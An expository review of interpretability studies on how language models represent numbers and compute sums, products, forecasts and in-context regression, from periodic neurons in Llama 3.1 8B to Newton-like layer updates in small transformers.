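On the circle of period 5, the remainders 3 and 4 add up to 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Several neurons produce this result together. Each contributes a vector in a fixed direction, scaled according to the inputs, and the sum of these vectors points to 2 on the circle.

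The circle of period 100 could in principle identify 22 alone. But 21 and 23 are each only 3.6 degrees from 22 on that circle, so the shorter periods help tell neighboring numbers apart, as they do in GPT-2 XL.

For this prompt, the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 were strongly active and indicated the right remainders, while the groups with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive. A remainder of 2 after division by 20 leaves 2, 22, 42 and 62 as possible sums, which on a 24-hour clock mean 02:00, 22:00, 18:00 and 14:00. The model therefore has to get the rough size of the sum from outside these 28 neurons.

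### Whether an estimate could come earlier

All the neurons work at the same time, so those with short periods cannot be refining an estimate that those with long periods have just made. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post for general readers by Goodfire, the company behind much of the research, describes the module as solving smaller problems in parallel. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly has separate routes for the size and the last digit. In Llama 3.1 8B, one MLP handles both size and remainders, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' account of GPT-2 XL, attention mostly handled remainders and MLPs mainly supplied the size.

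If the short-period neurons do use a rough answer, it must already be in the vector that reaches layer 18. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on sums of two numbers from 1 to 199 to look for waves in each layer. The waves begin to appear around layer 15, three layers before the MLP that does most of the adding.

This early signal probably comes from the model rather than the probes. A linear probe can estimate the size of a sum by adding copies of the two inputs itself, but it can't reproduce these waves that way. If the first number is fixed and the second runs from 1 to 199, the wave of period 10 goes through almost exactly 20 cycles, so its average is close to zero whatever the first number is. The same is true with the inputs exchanged, and for the other five periods. A sum of separate contributions from the two numbers therefore explains almost none of the wave. If a probe finds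 it, the model must have begun to combine the inputs.

An early start would also explain why the inputs to plain addition are hard to swap separately just before layer 18. But we don't know which part of the answer starts first, because the researchers give layer 15 as the approximate onset for the waves as a group and don't compare long and short periods. They describe the signal for the longer periods as strong but spread over many neighboring periods, which would make that comparison difficult.

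The set of 28 may also be missing some neurons for rough size. When only these neurons remained in the MLP, most of the additional mistakes involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods. Other neurons in layer 18 could therefore supply more information about rough size, but they would do so at the same time as the 28.

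Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the sum directly by setting the waves after layer 18 to the values for a different number. On average, the model's answer changed to match, but only when they made the waves ten times their natural strength. Even then, the method mostly failed on "three months after January" while working well on "seven months after January". They conclude that these waves alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

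Because the experiment changed all the chosen periods together, it also can't show whether a wrong size would disturb the last digit. It tested only one model, and other models may divide the work differently.

Yan's results suggest that size and digits become harder to separate in later layers. He looked for directions that change a single digit of a finished three-digit sum, for example from 423 to 453. A direction for the tens digit that worked when the hundreds digit was 4 usually failed when the hundreds digit was different, unless he rotated it to match. The same was true of the units digit when the tens digit changed. How Llama 3 8B stores a digit therefore depends on the larger digits next to it.

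This could come from a later step that uses the larger digits to work out the smaller ones. It could equally come from the model combining separately computed digits into a representation of one number, which it must do before it can output a single token. The mismatch between directions grows with depth, which fits either explanation.

### From 14 to February

Llama 3.1 8B answers the calendar questions in two stages, but the first stage gives an exact result. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6+8=14 and then converts 14 to February.

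Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving results between tasks at layer 18. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. These swaps worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. When they moved results from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time and never answered with a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after the swap, so the model had not yet reduced the sums to a month.

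The model's answer was sometimes 100 higher than the expected sum, such as 114 instead of 14, and the researchers counted these cases as successes. They suggest that the model never has to represent the hundreds digit in questions about months, because the sums are small. If so, the part they moved would determine the last two digits but not the hundreds digit.

The model's mistakes on the original questions suggest the same two stages. It got every question right when the sum was 12 or less and could be converted directly to a month. When the sum was above 12, so that it had to subtract one or more full years, it got 55% right. In many of the questions it got wrong, it had still computed the sum correctly. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model may compute 30 but then name the wrong month. Moving the results from questions it got wrong into addition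 prompts produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

Weekdays are messier, because the model's numbering of them seems to be shifted by four, with Monday as 5. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand this shift. They also did not study how the later layers turn 14 into February.

So one computation can feed another inside a single pass through the network, as an estimate followed by a correction would require. But 14 fully determines the answer, February, whereas a rough estimate would only narrow it to a range.

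*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another intermediate result of this kind in the same model. The model received a sequence of 29 numbers whose differences repeat in a pattern. For example, if 411, 417, 409 appears early on and the sequence ends with 444, 450, the next number should be 442, because the earlier step of +6 was followed by a step of −8.

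The model's predictions were off by 4.3 on average, only a little better than the error of about 5 from repeating the last number, since the steps range from −9 to 9. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore looked inside the model on 100 sequences that it continued exactly right. They copied the stored difference into a sequence consisting only of the number 100, and also directed the last token to the right position to retrieve it. From about layer 14 on, the model became more likely to answer 100 plus that difference, which shows that it had retrieved a number from earlier in the text and added it to a new one.

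### Intermediate results the model may not use

Exact intermediate results are easier to look for in expressions with two operations. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 3B on expressions such as "2+3*3=", where the model should multiply first to get 9, then add 2 to get 11. They kept the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly and applied the logit lens to each layer. In 2,799 of them (63.6%), the intermediate result, such as the 9 in this example, was the top token at some point between layers 16 and 27. The intermediate result always became the top token after an MLP, not after attention.

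This 9 is 2 away from the final answer, 11, and appears in a middle layer before 11 does. A researcher who measured only its distance to the final answer could mistake it for an estimate, as with a repeated operand in GPT-NeoX-20B.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained linear probes and could read the intermediate result from almost every layer, starting just after the first. This is much weaker evidence, because a weighted sum of the digits accounts for 88% of the variation in products of two digits from 1 to 9. A probe can therefore score well even if the model hasn't multiplied anything.

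The study doesn't test whether the model uses the product, 9, to get 11. The product might be a by-product, with the model computing the final answer another way. The study also doesn't explain the other 36.4% of expressions, where the intermediate result never reached the top. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) addresses a similar split in two-step tasks that include questions of fact. It reports that swapping the intermediate value has a clearly different effect depending on whether the model shows signs of working in steps or of going straight to the answer.

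*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gives a clear example of a value that is present but unused. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city. From layer 12 on, a simple readout at the last token identified the country in 92 to 100% of cases, but replacing the entire vector at that token did not change the answer at layers up to 20. The model used the country at the city's token, where swapping only the directions for the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

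Merin also tested arithmetic in which one equation depends on another, such as b=2+3 and a=4+b, and had the model give a immediately. He used pairs of problems that differed in one digit, and copied from one problem into the other everything the model held at the five token positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. If the model had stored b at those positions and used it later, the answer should have changed accordingly, but it did in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the digit that differed changed the answer as predicted in 88 to 90% of pairs.

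Qwen2.5-7B therefore does not seem to compute b when it reads the equation and then carry it forward separately. It could still compute b just before the answer, which this experiment would not detect.

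## Multiplication and forecasts: the size of an answer before its digits

Most of the sums in the experiments so far fit in a single token. Products and forecasts are often longer, so a model has to write them from left to right in several passes through its layers. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, a model with one token per digit writes the 2 first. If the answer has six digits, that 2 already limits it to between 200,000 and 299,999.

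Every model that writes numbers this way outputs the rough part of the answer before the exact part, however it computes them. That order is across output tokens, while the question about layers concerns a single pass. We could ask, for example, whether the vector that yields the first 2 went through a vaguer stage, or whether it already contains the final 4. Later passes can also read the digits already in the text, so a model can build on a rough answer across tokens even if it never does so across layers.

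A product of two three-digit numbers can have five or six digits, so the first digit doesn't fully determine its size. When a model writes one digit at a time, the length of the answer is clear only once the model stops.

### The first and last digits of 592 × 392

The first and last digits of this product are easy to work out by hand. Rounding the inputs gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which begins with 2, and multiplying the last digits gives 2 × 2 = 4. The rounded product is 3.4% too high, which is enough to make its second digit wrong.

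In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) showed two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, two solved examples and then gave them the problem. To measure confidence, they ran each model many times with a random part of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and counted how often each digit came out. Both models confidently gave 2 as the first digit, but only about 20% of runs gave 4 as the sixth.

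The most common output in the sixth position was the marker that ends the answer. If a model stops after five digits, its answer is about a tenth of the right size even if the first digit is correct, so a correct first digit is weaker evidence of a good size estimate than it seems.

The gap between the first and last digits also appeared in other multiplication problems, ten for each combination of factor lengths from two to five digits. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, Llama 2 13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit 0.13. Mistral 7B, which is better at arithmetic, gave them 0.99 and 0.22.

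Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably round the inputs internally, but they did not look inside the network. Rounding each input to one digit often gives the wrong first digit. For example, 649 × 349 is 226,501, while 600 × 300 is 180,000. A model could also have learned which first digits tend to go with which inputs, without representing a rounded number. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared how readily newer models continue the openings of different written solutions. The models favored splitting a factor into parts, such as 592 × 300 + 592 × 90 + 592 × 2, over rounding or working in columns. This is weak evidence about what happens inside a model that writes only the answer.

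When Gambardella and colleagues supplied the first five digits, 23206, the probability of a final 4 doubled in the smaller Llama model and more than tripled in the larger one. A pathway that computed the last digit from 2 × 2 alone would give 4 regardless of the earlier digits, so the last digit in these models evidently depends on the digits already written. This resembles staged computation, except that the earlier result reaches the later step through the text. The researchers suggest an alternative explanation, that a model's activations may differ when its text so far contains mistakes, and that it then tends to make more.

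### Multiplication without written steps since 2025

Recent large models do much better. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models multiply two four-digit numbers and answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right and GPT-5.5 98.5%, compared with 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 33.2% for GPT-5.2. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. Even so, trouble with the last digit is clearly not a general limit of language models. In *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025, updated June 2026), an informal check that did not rule out written steps, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right for numbers of up to nine digits.

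Small models still make many mistakes. Bolton and colleagues tested five of them on 16,991 products. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right overall but only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers, and Llama 3.2 3B got 25.0% right overall. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model estimated the size well, because a single wrong digit can produce an error that small. For example, 95 × 95 is 9,025, and an answer of 9,125 is off by 1.1%.

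The leading columns are more informative. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of the model's wrong digits are off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column, 85% are. An estimate slightly too high or too low would produce such errors whenever it crossed a digit boundary. Bolton and colleagues instead attribute them to inaccurate carries. Only their largest problems have digits in these columns.

Small networks can learn to multiply exactly if training helps them keep intermediate results. According to Dataconomy's *standard ai models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025), networks with up to 12 layers solved less than 1% of four-digit multiplication problems after standard training, while a network trained with Implicit Chain of Thought solved 100%. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that, in the same research, a two-layer network reached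 99% when it was also trained to track running sums. The successful networks store products of digit pairs and retrieve them later. They work in stages, but the intermediate results are exact.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

In networks trained on multiplication, accuracy depends strongly on the digit's position. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits. Both models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. The pattern was the same whether the models were trained on 6,480 problems or ten times as many.

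Long multiplication of 592 × 392 shows why the middle is harder.

| Column | Products of digits | Carry from the right | Total | Digits written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×2 = 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tens | 9×2 + 2×9 = 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 5×2 + 9×9 + 2×3 = 97 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Thousands | 5×9 + 9×3 = 72 | 10 | 82 | 2 |
| Ten thousands and above | 5×3 = 15 | 8 | 23 | 23 |

The last digit depends on one digit from each number, while the hundreds digit depends on all six. A small error in one column can also make the next digit wrong, as would happen to the thousands digit if the hundreds column came to 99 instead of 100.

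Deng and colleagues measured how often a few input digits determine each output digit. Two input digits always determine the last output digit, and the leading input digits usually determine the first. In their example of 93 × 47, the leading digits give 9 × 4 = 36, which would put the answer in the 3,000s, but the product is 4,371. They conclude that models first learn the shortcuts that need the fewest input digits.

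A model that computes a rough size and a last digit separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for 36+59, should be highly accurate on the first and last digits. But these aren't enough to determine a long product, since 10,000 six-digit numbers begin with 2 and end with 4. To get 232,064 from a size estimate and an exact last digit, the model would need an estimate within 5 of the answer, an error of about 0.002%. A model that gets such products right must therefore compute the middle digits in some other way.

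### How far ahead a model looks for a carry

Even addition is awkward to write from the left, because carries move from right to left. The first digit of 147+255=402 is 4 only because 7+5 produces a carry, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use only the next column to predict a carry. This works for 147+293, because 4+9 produces a carry whatever the units are. For 147+255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit could be 3 or 4 depending on the units, which the model doesn't use.

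The tens of two numbers can add up to any of 19 values, and only a sum of 9 is ambiguous, so Baeumel and colleagues predict that the first digit will be right in

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

of cases. Without solved examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral 7B 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B 98.8%. But the 19 sums are not equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so for random numbers the rule should be right only about 95% of the time. Gemma 2 9B exceeds both figures, which suggests that it uses some information about the units.

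A more direct test used separate sets of 100 problems for each carry pattern. The models had trouble mainly where the tens added up to 9, as the rule predicts. This difficulty also becomes more common with more numbers to add. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous. The predicted accuracy for the first digit then falls to 88%.

Baeumel and colleagues also probed the models as they wrote the first digit. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which write one digit at a time, the probes identified the units digit with at most 24% accuracy at any layer, but did better on the tens digit. In Llama 3 8B, which writes all three digits as one token, they identified every digit well. The digit-by-digit models therefore seem to produce the leading digit before the exact ending has formed anywhere in the network. However, the probes had only 4,500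 training examples, so they could have missed a units digit encoded in a way that is harder to detect.

One kind of mistake hints that the size of the answer still affects the digits after the first. For 256+142=398, a model may wrongly start with 4 and then write 400. Assuming a carry out of the tens column would have given 498, and assuming one out of the units column would have given 408. The answer 400 is closer to the correct sum than either, as if the later digits were chosen to offset the error in the first. Baeumel and colleagues explain the answer 391 to 246+155=401 similarly, but a model that dropped the carry from the units would also write 391.

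### Networks learn the leading digits of a sum first

The order in which a network learns to produce digits is separate from the order in which it writes or computes them. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, with six layers and about 10 million parameters, to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit of the sum first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when the researchers reversed the output so that the units digit came first, as in the usual method of adding from the right.

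The statistics of the training data may explain this, because a single input digit helps predict only the leading digit of the sum. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the sum is likely to be large. If one of them ends in 9, the sum's last digit is still equally likely to be any digit, because the last digits of the other three numbers are random.

Lower digits become easier to learn once the network has some information about carries. For example, when two numbers are added with no carry from the units, a tens digit of 1 can produce a carry only if the other tens digit is 9, which makes the sum's tens digit 0. Zhao and colleagues found that each sharp drop in the training loss coincided with the network learning one of these relationships.

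They then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the lower digits stayed close to chance even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. To check that the random labels were not just adding noise, they restored the correct digits but stopped counting errors in the thousands place. The other three digits still had error rates near 90%. In this version, the thousands digit came last in the output, so the network could not have read it while writing the others. Learning the exact digits evidently depended on something the network acquired internally by learning the size.

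This is the best hint so far that rough information can support exact computation, but it concerns training. A trained network might still use an internal estimate of the carry to compute lower digits, or the estimate might be needed only during training. Zhao and colleagues did not change a trained network's activations to find out which.

Multiplication follows a different order. When the networks multiplied a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, they learned the digits of the answer from both ends at once. Here the last digit of one input alone does give a clue to the last digit of the product. If the single digit is 5, for example, the product must end in 0 or 5.

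### Reading a forecast before the model writes it

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested whether a model making a forecast has settled on the size of a number before writing any of it. The model was Llama 2 7B, which uses a separate token for each digit. It received 3 to 40 numbers separated by commas and predicted the next one. The series came from sine waves, pulses, random noise and similar functions. The narrowest scale ran from −1 to 1 and the widest from −10,000 to 10,000. For each series, the researchers recorded the number the model wrote when it always chose its most probable token. They also sampled 100 forecasts from the model and calculated their mean and median.

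Their probe used the vectors at the final comma, before the model had written any part of its forecast. It joined the vectors from the last eight layers into a list of 32,768 values and passed them to two small neural networks. One predicted the exponent m of the forecast y, and the other predicted a scaled value r:

m = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋

predicted forecast = r · 10^m

For a forecast of 5,280, m is 3 and r is 5.28. The researchers trained the exponent network first, froze it, and then trained the value network. To make a prediction, they averaged the results for the three most likely exponents, weighted by their probabilities.

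The probe identified the exponent with more than 90% accuracy. For series between −1 and 1, it predicted the number the model would write with a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.065 for using the average of the series and 0.109 for repeating the last value. The square root of 0.015 is about 0.12, so the probe could usually distinguish 0.3 from 0.7 but not 0.31 from 0.32. The numbers in these series had four decimal places, so the probe recovered only a rough version of what the model was about to write.

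The vectors also contain information about how much the forecasts vary. The researchers trained a similar probe to predict seven quantiles, the values below which given shares of the random forecasts fall. The probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the forecasts.

### What the split into exponent and value shows

Piskorz and colleagues split the probe into exponent and value to deal with numbers of very different sizes. A 1% error in a forecast of 5,000 is 50, which adds 2,500 to the squared error, while a 1% error in a forecast of 0.5 adds almost nothing. An ordinary probe would therefore mainly fit the largest numbers. Since they chose the split for this reason, it doesn't show that the model itself starts with the exponent as a rough answer and then refines it into the value.

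The order also came from the probe's design. Both networks read the same eight layers, and the researchers put the exponent first in training because they found that this worked better. On the narrowest range of numbers, a probe with no split also worked, though its error was 0.0255, compared with 0.0150 with the split. The split makes the forecast easier to extract, but that doesn't show that Llama 2 stores an exponent, just as a probe that predicted "odd or even" first would not show that the model starts with parity.

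More relevant evidence comes from separate probes that the researchers trained on each layer from 16 to 32. For the forecast the model actually writes, probe accuracy varied little between layers and was highest near the end. For the mean forecast, both the exponent and the scaled value were most readable around layer 30. If the model had computed the exponent before the value, the exponent should have been most readable at an earlier layer. The comparison left out the first 15 layers, so an earlier estimate remains possible.

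The model may also need little computation to find the exponent. In a series of numbers around 5,000, the next one is probably in the thousands too, so copying the last exponent would often be right. Piskorz and colleagues do not report how accurate this would be. The probe predicts the value much better than copying the last value does, but the probe may have done part of the forecasting itself. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that uses only the series, predicted the true next value almost as well as Llama 2, with an error of 0.072 compared with 0.067.

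The probe depends on its training data, which is another reason for caution. When the researchers trained it only on artificial series and tested it on real ones, such as birth records and airline passenger numbers, its 90% intervals contained 67.7% of the model's forecasts.

### The size of a number in the prompt

A model can represent the size of a number it has read without having estimated anything. In "592 × 392", both inputs are in the text, but the model must combine their sizes to estimate the product.

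Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested how well linear probes can read the size of an input number by predicting its logarithm from the vector at its last token. In Mistral 7B, the best probe had a median error of 2.3% on artificial questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", and its predictions matched the true logarithms almost perfectly (R² above 0.998). On numbers in scientific papers on arXiv, the median error was 19.06% and R² was 0.51.

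The near-perfect result depends on the format. A probe trained on ordinary numbers did much worse on scientific notation (R² of 0.56), and one trained on scientific notation did even worse on ordinary numbers (0.34). Yuchi and colleagues say the probes are overfitted to specific prompts. The larger error on real papers probably better reflects how precisely a single direction represents size in general.

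The models also fail to use much of this information. When asked which of the two numbers was larger, seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70% of the time, while a linear probe on the same models' activations was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Mistral 7B was at chance, but its probe scored 96.4%. Yuchi and colleagues note that their probes show what information a model represents but can't show whether the model uses it.

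A logarithmic representation of the inputs could, in principle, provide a quick estimate of a product, because

log(a × b) = log a + log b

For 592 × 392, the base-10 logarithms are about 2.772 and 2.593. Their sum is about 5.366, which is the logarithm of about 232,000. If a model's values for both inputs were 2.3% too high or too low, its estimate would be between about 221,000 and 243,000, and the first digit would still be 2. With errors of 19%, the estimate could range from about 152,000 to 329,000. None of these studies tests whether a model multiplies this way. A linear probe could also do this addition itself, so finding the rough size of a product in the activations would not prove that the model had computed it.

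### Is the scale logarithmic?

On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. Such a scale would suit rough estimates, since errors would be proportional to the number, but it would make large neighboring numbers hard to tell apart. Researchers disagree about whether language models use one.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, took groups of numbers close to successive powers of ten and placed them on a line along the direction in which their vectors varied most. They then measured the ratio of each gap between groups to the previous gap. This ratio should be 10 on an ordinary scale and 1 on a logarithmic one. In six models, it ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, which points to strong compression. But when they used the direction that best tracked the numbers themselves, it ranged from 1.15 to about 15, so the result depends heavily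 on the direction chosen.

The length of the numbers may explain part of the compression. Each power of ten adds one digit, so a model that tracked only the number of digits would also space the groups evenly. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random strings of letters, which have a length but no numerical size. The growth factors were again small, from 0.16 to 1.21, although some models did not keep the strings in order.

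*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) provides stronger evidence for compression, and its main predictions were registered in advance. It compared distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A logarithmic scale fit better than a linear one in all 16 later layers in both models. In Llama's best-fitting layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear scale. Digit count also mattered, but much less than logarithmic size.

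Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a nearly perfect line to GPT-J's vectors for small numbers. Cacioli argues that linear probes succeed because a smooth curve looks straight over a short range, but that can't fully explain this fit, because a logarithmic curve bends sharply between 1 and 99. Another explanation is that the vectors contain several directions related to size, with different spacing along each.

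The study also provides little evidence about the separate digits and waves that other researchers have found. Sixteen of Cacioli's 26 numbers are multiples of 10, so they share a last digit and a position on a wave of period 10. A model could have both a compressed scale for size and exact waves for remainders, and most of these distances would still reflect only size.

Cacioli then shifted Llama's vectors along a direction for size while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The shift had more effect where the logarithmic pattern was weaker. At layer 5, it affected the answer about four times as much as a shift in a random direction, but at layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, only 1.2 times as much. The later layers may rely on a direction that Cacioli did not test, because with 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, many directions would have fit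 the sizes equally well.

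## Regression from examples: layers that behave like successive approximations

"Estimate, then refine" has an exact meaning when the task is fitting a line or a plane to data. Mathematicians know how fast different methods approach the answer, so researchers can predict how the error should fall from layer to layer, a prediction the studies of addition lacked. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers only on this task and compared their layers with the steps of those methods.

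### The task

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (2, 6) and (5, 15), followed by a 4. The pairs fit the rule y = 3x, so the network should output 12. In the full task, each x is a list of 20 numbers, and

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The 20 weights are new in every prompt, so the network has to infer them from the examples. This is called in-context learning. The setup comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), in which a trained transformer came close to least squares, the standard method of fitting. Least squares needs 20 examples to find the weights exactly. The transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

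Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, looked at the individual layers of such a network, which had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Its inputs are lists of numbers instead of tokens, and its output is a number too:

prediction = u · h + v

where h is the final vector at the last position. To get a prediction from an earlier layer, they froze the network and trained new values of u and v for that layer. This is similar to a tuned lens, except that the target is the correct answer, not the model's own output.

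Unlike a linear probe for a sum, this readout can't compute the answer itself, because the answer requires multiplying each weight by an entry of the new x. The weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so adding a term that depends only on the examples to one that depends only on the new x would have no predictive value. If the readout is accurate, the network must already have combined information from the examples with the new x.

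### Newton's iteration and gradient descent

With a single input, least squares multiplies each x by its y, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared x values. For the pairs above, this gives (12 + 75) / (4 + 25) = 87/29 = 3. The division is the hard part for a network that mainly adds and multiplies. Newton's iteration finds the reciprocal 1/a without dividing. If x(k) now stands for the kth estimate of 1/a, the next one is

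x(k+1) = 2x(k) − a·x(k)²

The relative error of an estimate is 1 − a·x(k), and substituting the formula shows that each step squares it:

1 − a·x(k+1) = 1 − 2a·x(k) + a²·x(k)² = (1 − a·x(k))²

Gradient descent instead takes a step proportional to the remaining error, with a fixed step size η:

x(k+1) = x(k) − η·(a·x(k) − 1)

This multiplies the relative error by 1 − ηa at each step. The table shows both methods computing 1/7 = 0.142857… from a first guess of 0.1, with η = 0.1.

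| Steps | Newton's estimate | Relative error | Gradient descent's estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.1 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 9% | 0.13 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.1417 | 0.81% | 0.139 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.14285 | 0.0066% | 0.1417 | 0.81% |

In this example, gradient descent needs seven steps to get as close as Newton's iteration does in three, and for any k it needs 2ᵏ − 1 steps to match k Newton steps. A step size of 1/7 would reach the answer in one step, but choosing it would require already knowing the answer.

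Both methods are staged computations, since each estimate is an input to the next. With 20 inputs, a becomes a 20-by-20 matrix S calculated from the examples, and the estimates of its inverse follow the same rule:

M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k)·S·M(k)

### Three Newton steps per layer

To match layers with steps of Newton's iteration, Fu and colleagues listed each layer's errors on a prompt, one for each number of examples seen so far. They made the same list for Newton's iteration after k steps and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. They matched each layer with the k that gave the highest average similarity.

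Layer 3 best matched the result of 2 Newton steps, layer 4 matched 5, layer 5 matched 8, layer 7 matched 14 and layer 9 matched 20. Over this range, each layer advances the prediction by about three steps. The trend ends in the last few layers, where both the network and Newton's iteration have practically reached the least-squares answer.

The similarity scores alone are weak evidence of which method the model uses. At the last layer, the best score was 0.994 for Newton's iteration, 0.987 for gradient descent and 0.994 for a third method, conjugate gradient. All three approach the same answer, so their errors have to become similar. The pace of improvement across layers is better evidence. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, as it should if the layers advance at Newton's pace, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds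 of steps.

The methods differed more on a harder version of the task, in which Fu and colleagues gave half of the directions in the data 100 times the variance of the others. This slows gradient descent because one step size has to suit every direction. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still matched Newton's iteration after 21 steps, about as many as before.

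They also trained a 10-layer LSTM on the original task. A readout from its first layer was as accurate as one from its last, so retraining the readout does not by itself make accuracy improve with depth.

Fu and colleagues conclude only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that takes the curvature of the error into account. They do not claim that it runs Newton's iteration specifically. Another fast method, BFGS, also advances in step with the layers.

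They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton steps with k + 8 layers, which would allow only four steps in a 12-layer network. The trained network appeared to make about 20, so it must use a different method. The proof also uses a simpler form of attention than the trained network does.

### What matching errors can't show

Different algorithms can produce the same errors. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a very small transformer that fits a line with an average error of 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size match that error, but the network seems too simple to run four such steps, and the paper attributes its accuracy to a direct formula.

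Even a perfect match at every layer would not show that each layer uses the previous estimate. The estimates of 1/7 in the table are also running totals of a series:

1/7 = 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.009 + 0.0027 + …

Gradient descent adds one term at each step, and Newton's iteration adds one, then two, then four. A network could instead compute each term directly from the inputs and sum the terms in the residual stream. A readout would give the same sequence of improving estimates, even though the network computed the terms in parallel.

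A researcher could distinguish the two by changing an estimate partway through. If 0.1417 were raised to 0.15, Newton's next step would correct it to 0.1425, whereas a network that only added the remaining terms would end at about 0.151. Fu and colleagues report no such intervention in their main text, so their evidence for staged computation is indirect.

Two replies from 2025 question whether these networks learn a numerical algorithm at all. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained separate transformers of different depths, up to 64 layers, on problems with five weights. At first, accuracy improved faster with depth than gradient descent improves with steps, as in the earlier study. But accuracy hardly differed between 32 and 64 layers, and the best squared error was almost a million times the smallest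 that ordinary computer arithmetic allows.

They also made the target values ten times larger than in training. Newton's iteration and gradient descent would make their predictions ten times larger, which would raise the squared error about a hundredfold. A 12-layer transformer's error rose by a factor of 100 million. One reason for the limited precision may be that both algorithms depend on multiplication, which standard attention can't do exactly, as Liu and colleagues prove for a single layer.

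Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a network on inputs confined to 10 of the 20 dimensions. The network then failed on inputs that extended into the other 10, though least squares handles such inputs equally well.

These failures show that the networks did not learn a general method. They are weaker evidence against successive approximation on familiar problems, because training does not correct errors in a network's steps on inputs it never receives.

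### An update rule read from the weights

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, worked out the algorithm from the trained weights instead of relying on error curves. Their transformer has no MLPs and uses simplified attention without softmax. It fills in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case.

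They removed attention heads and rounded weights as long as accuracy held up, which left one head and three important numbers per layer. The resulting rule reproduces the network's activations at every layer, with an average squared difference of at most about 0.0005. This layer-by-layer match is much stronger evidence than a match between final errors. The rule gradually evens out differences in scale between directions in the data, much as Newton's iteration does, and converges similarly fast.

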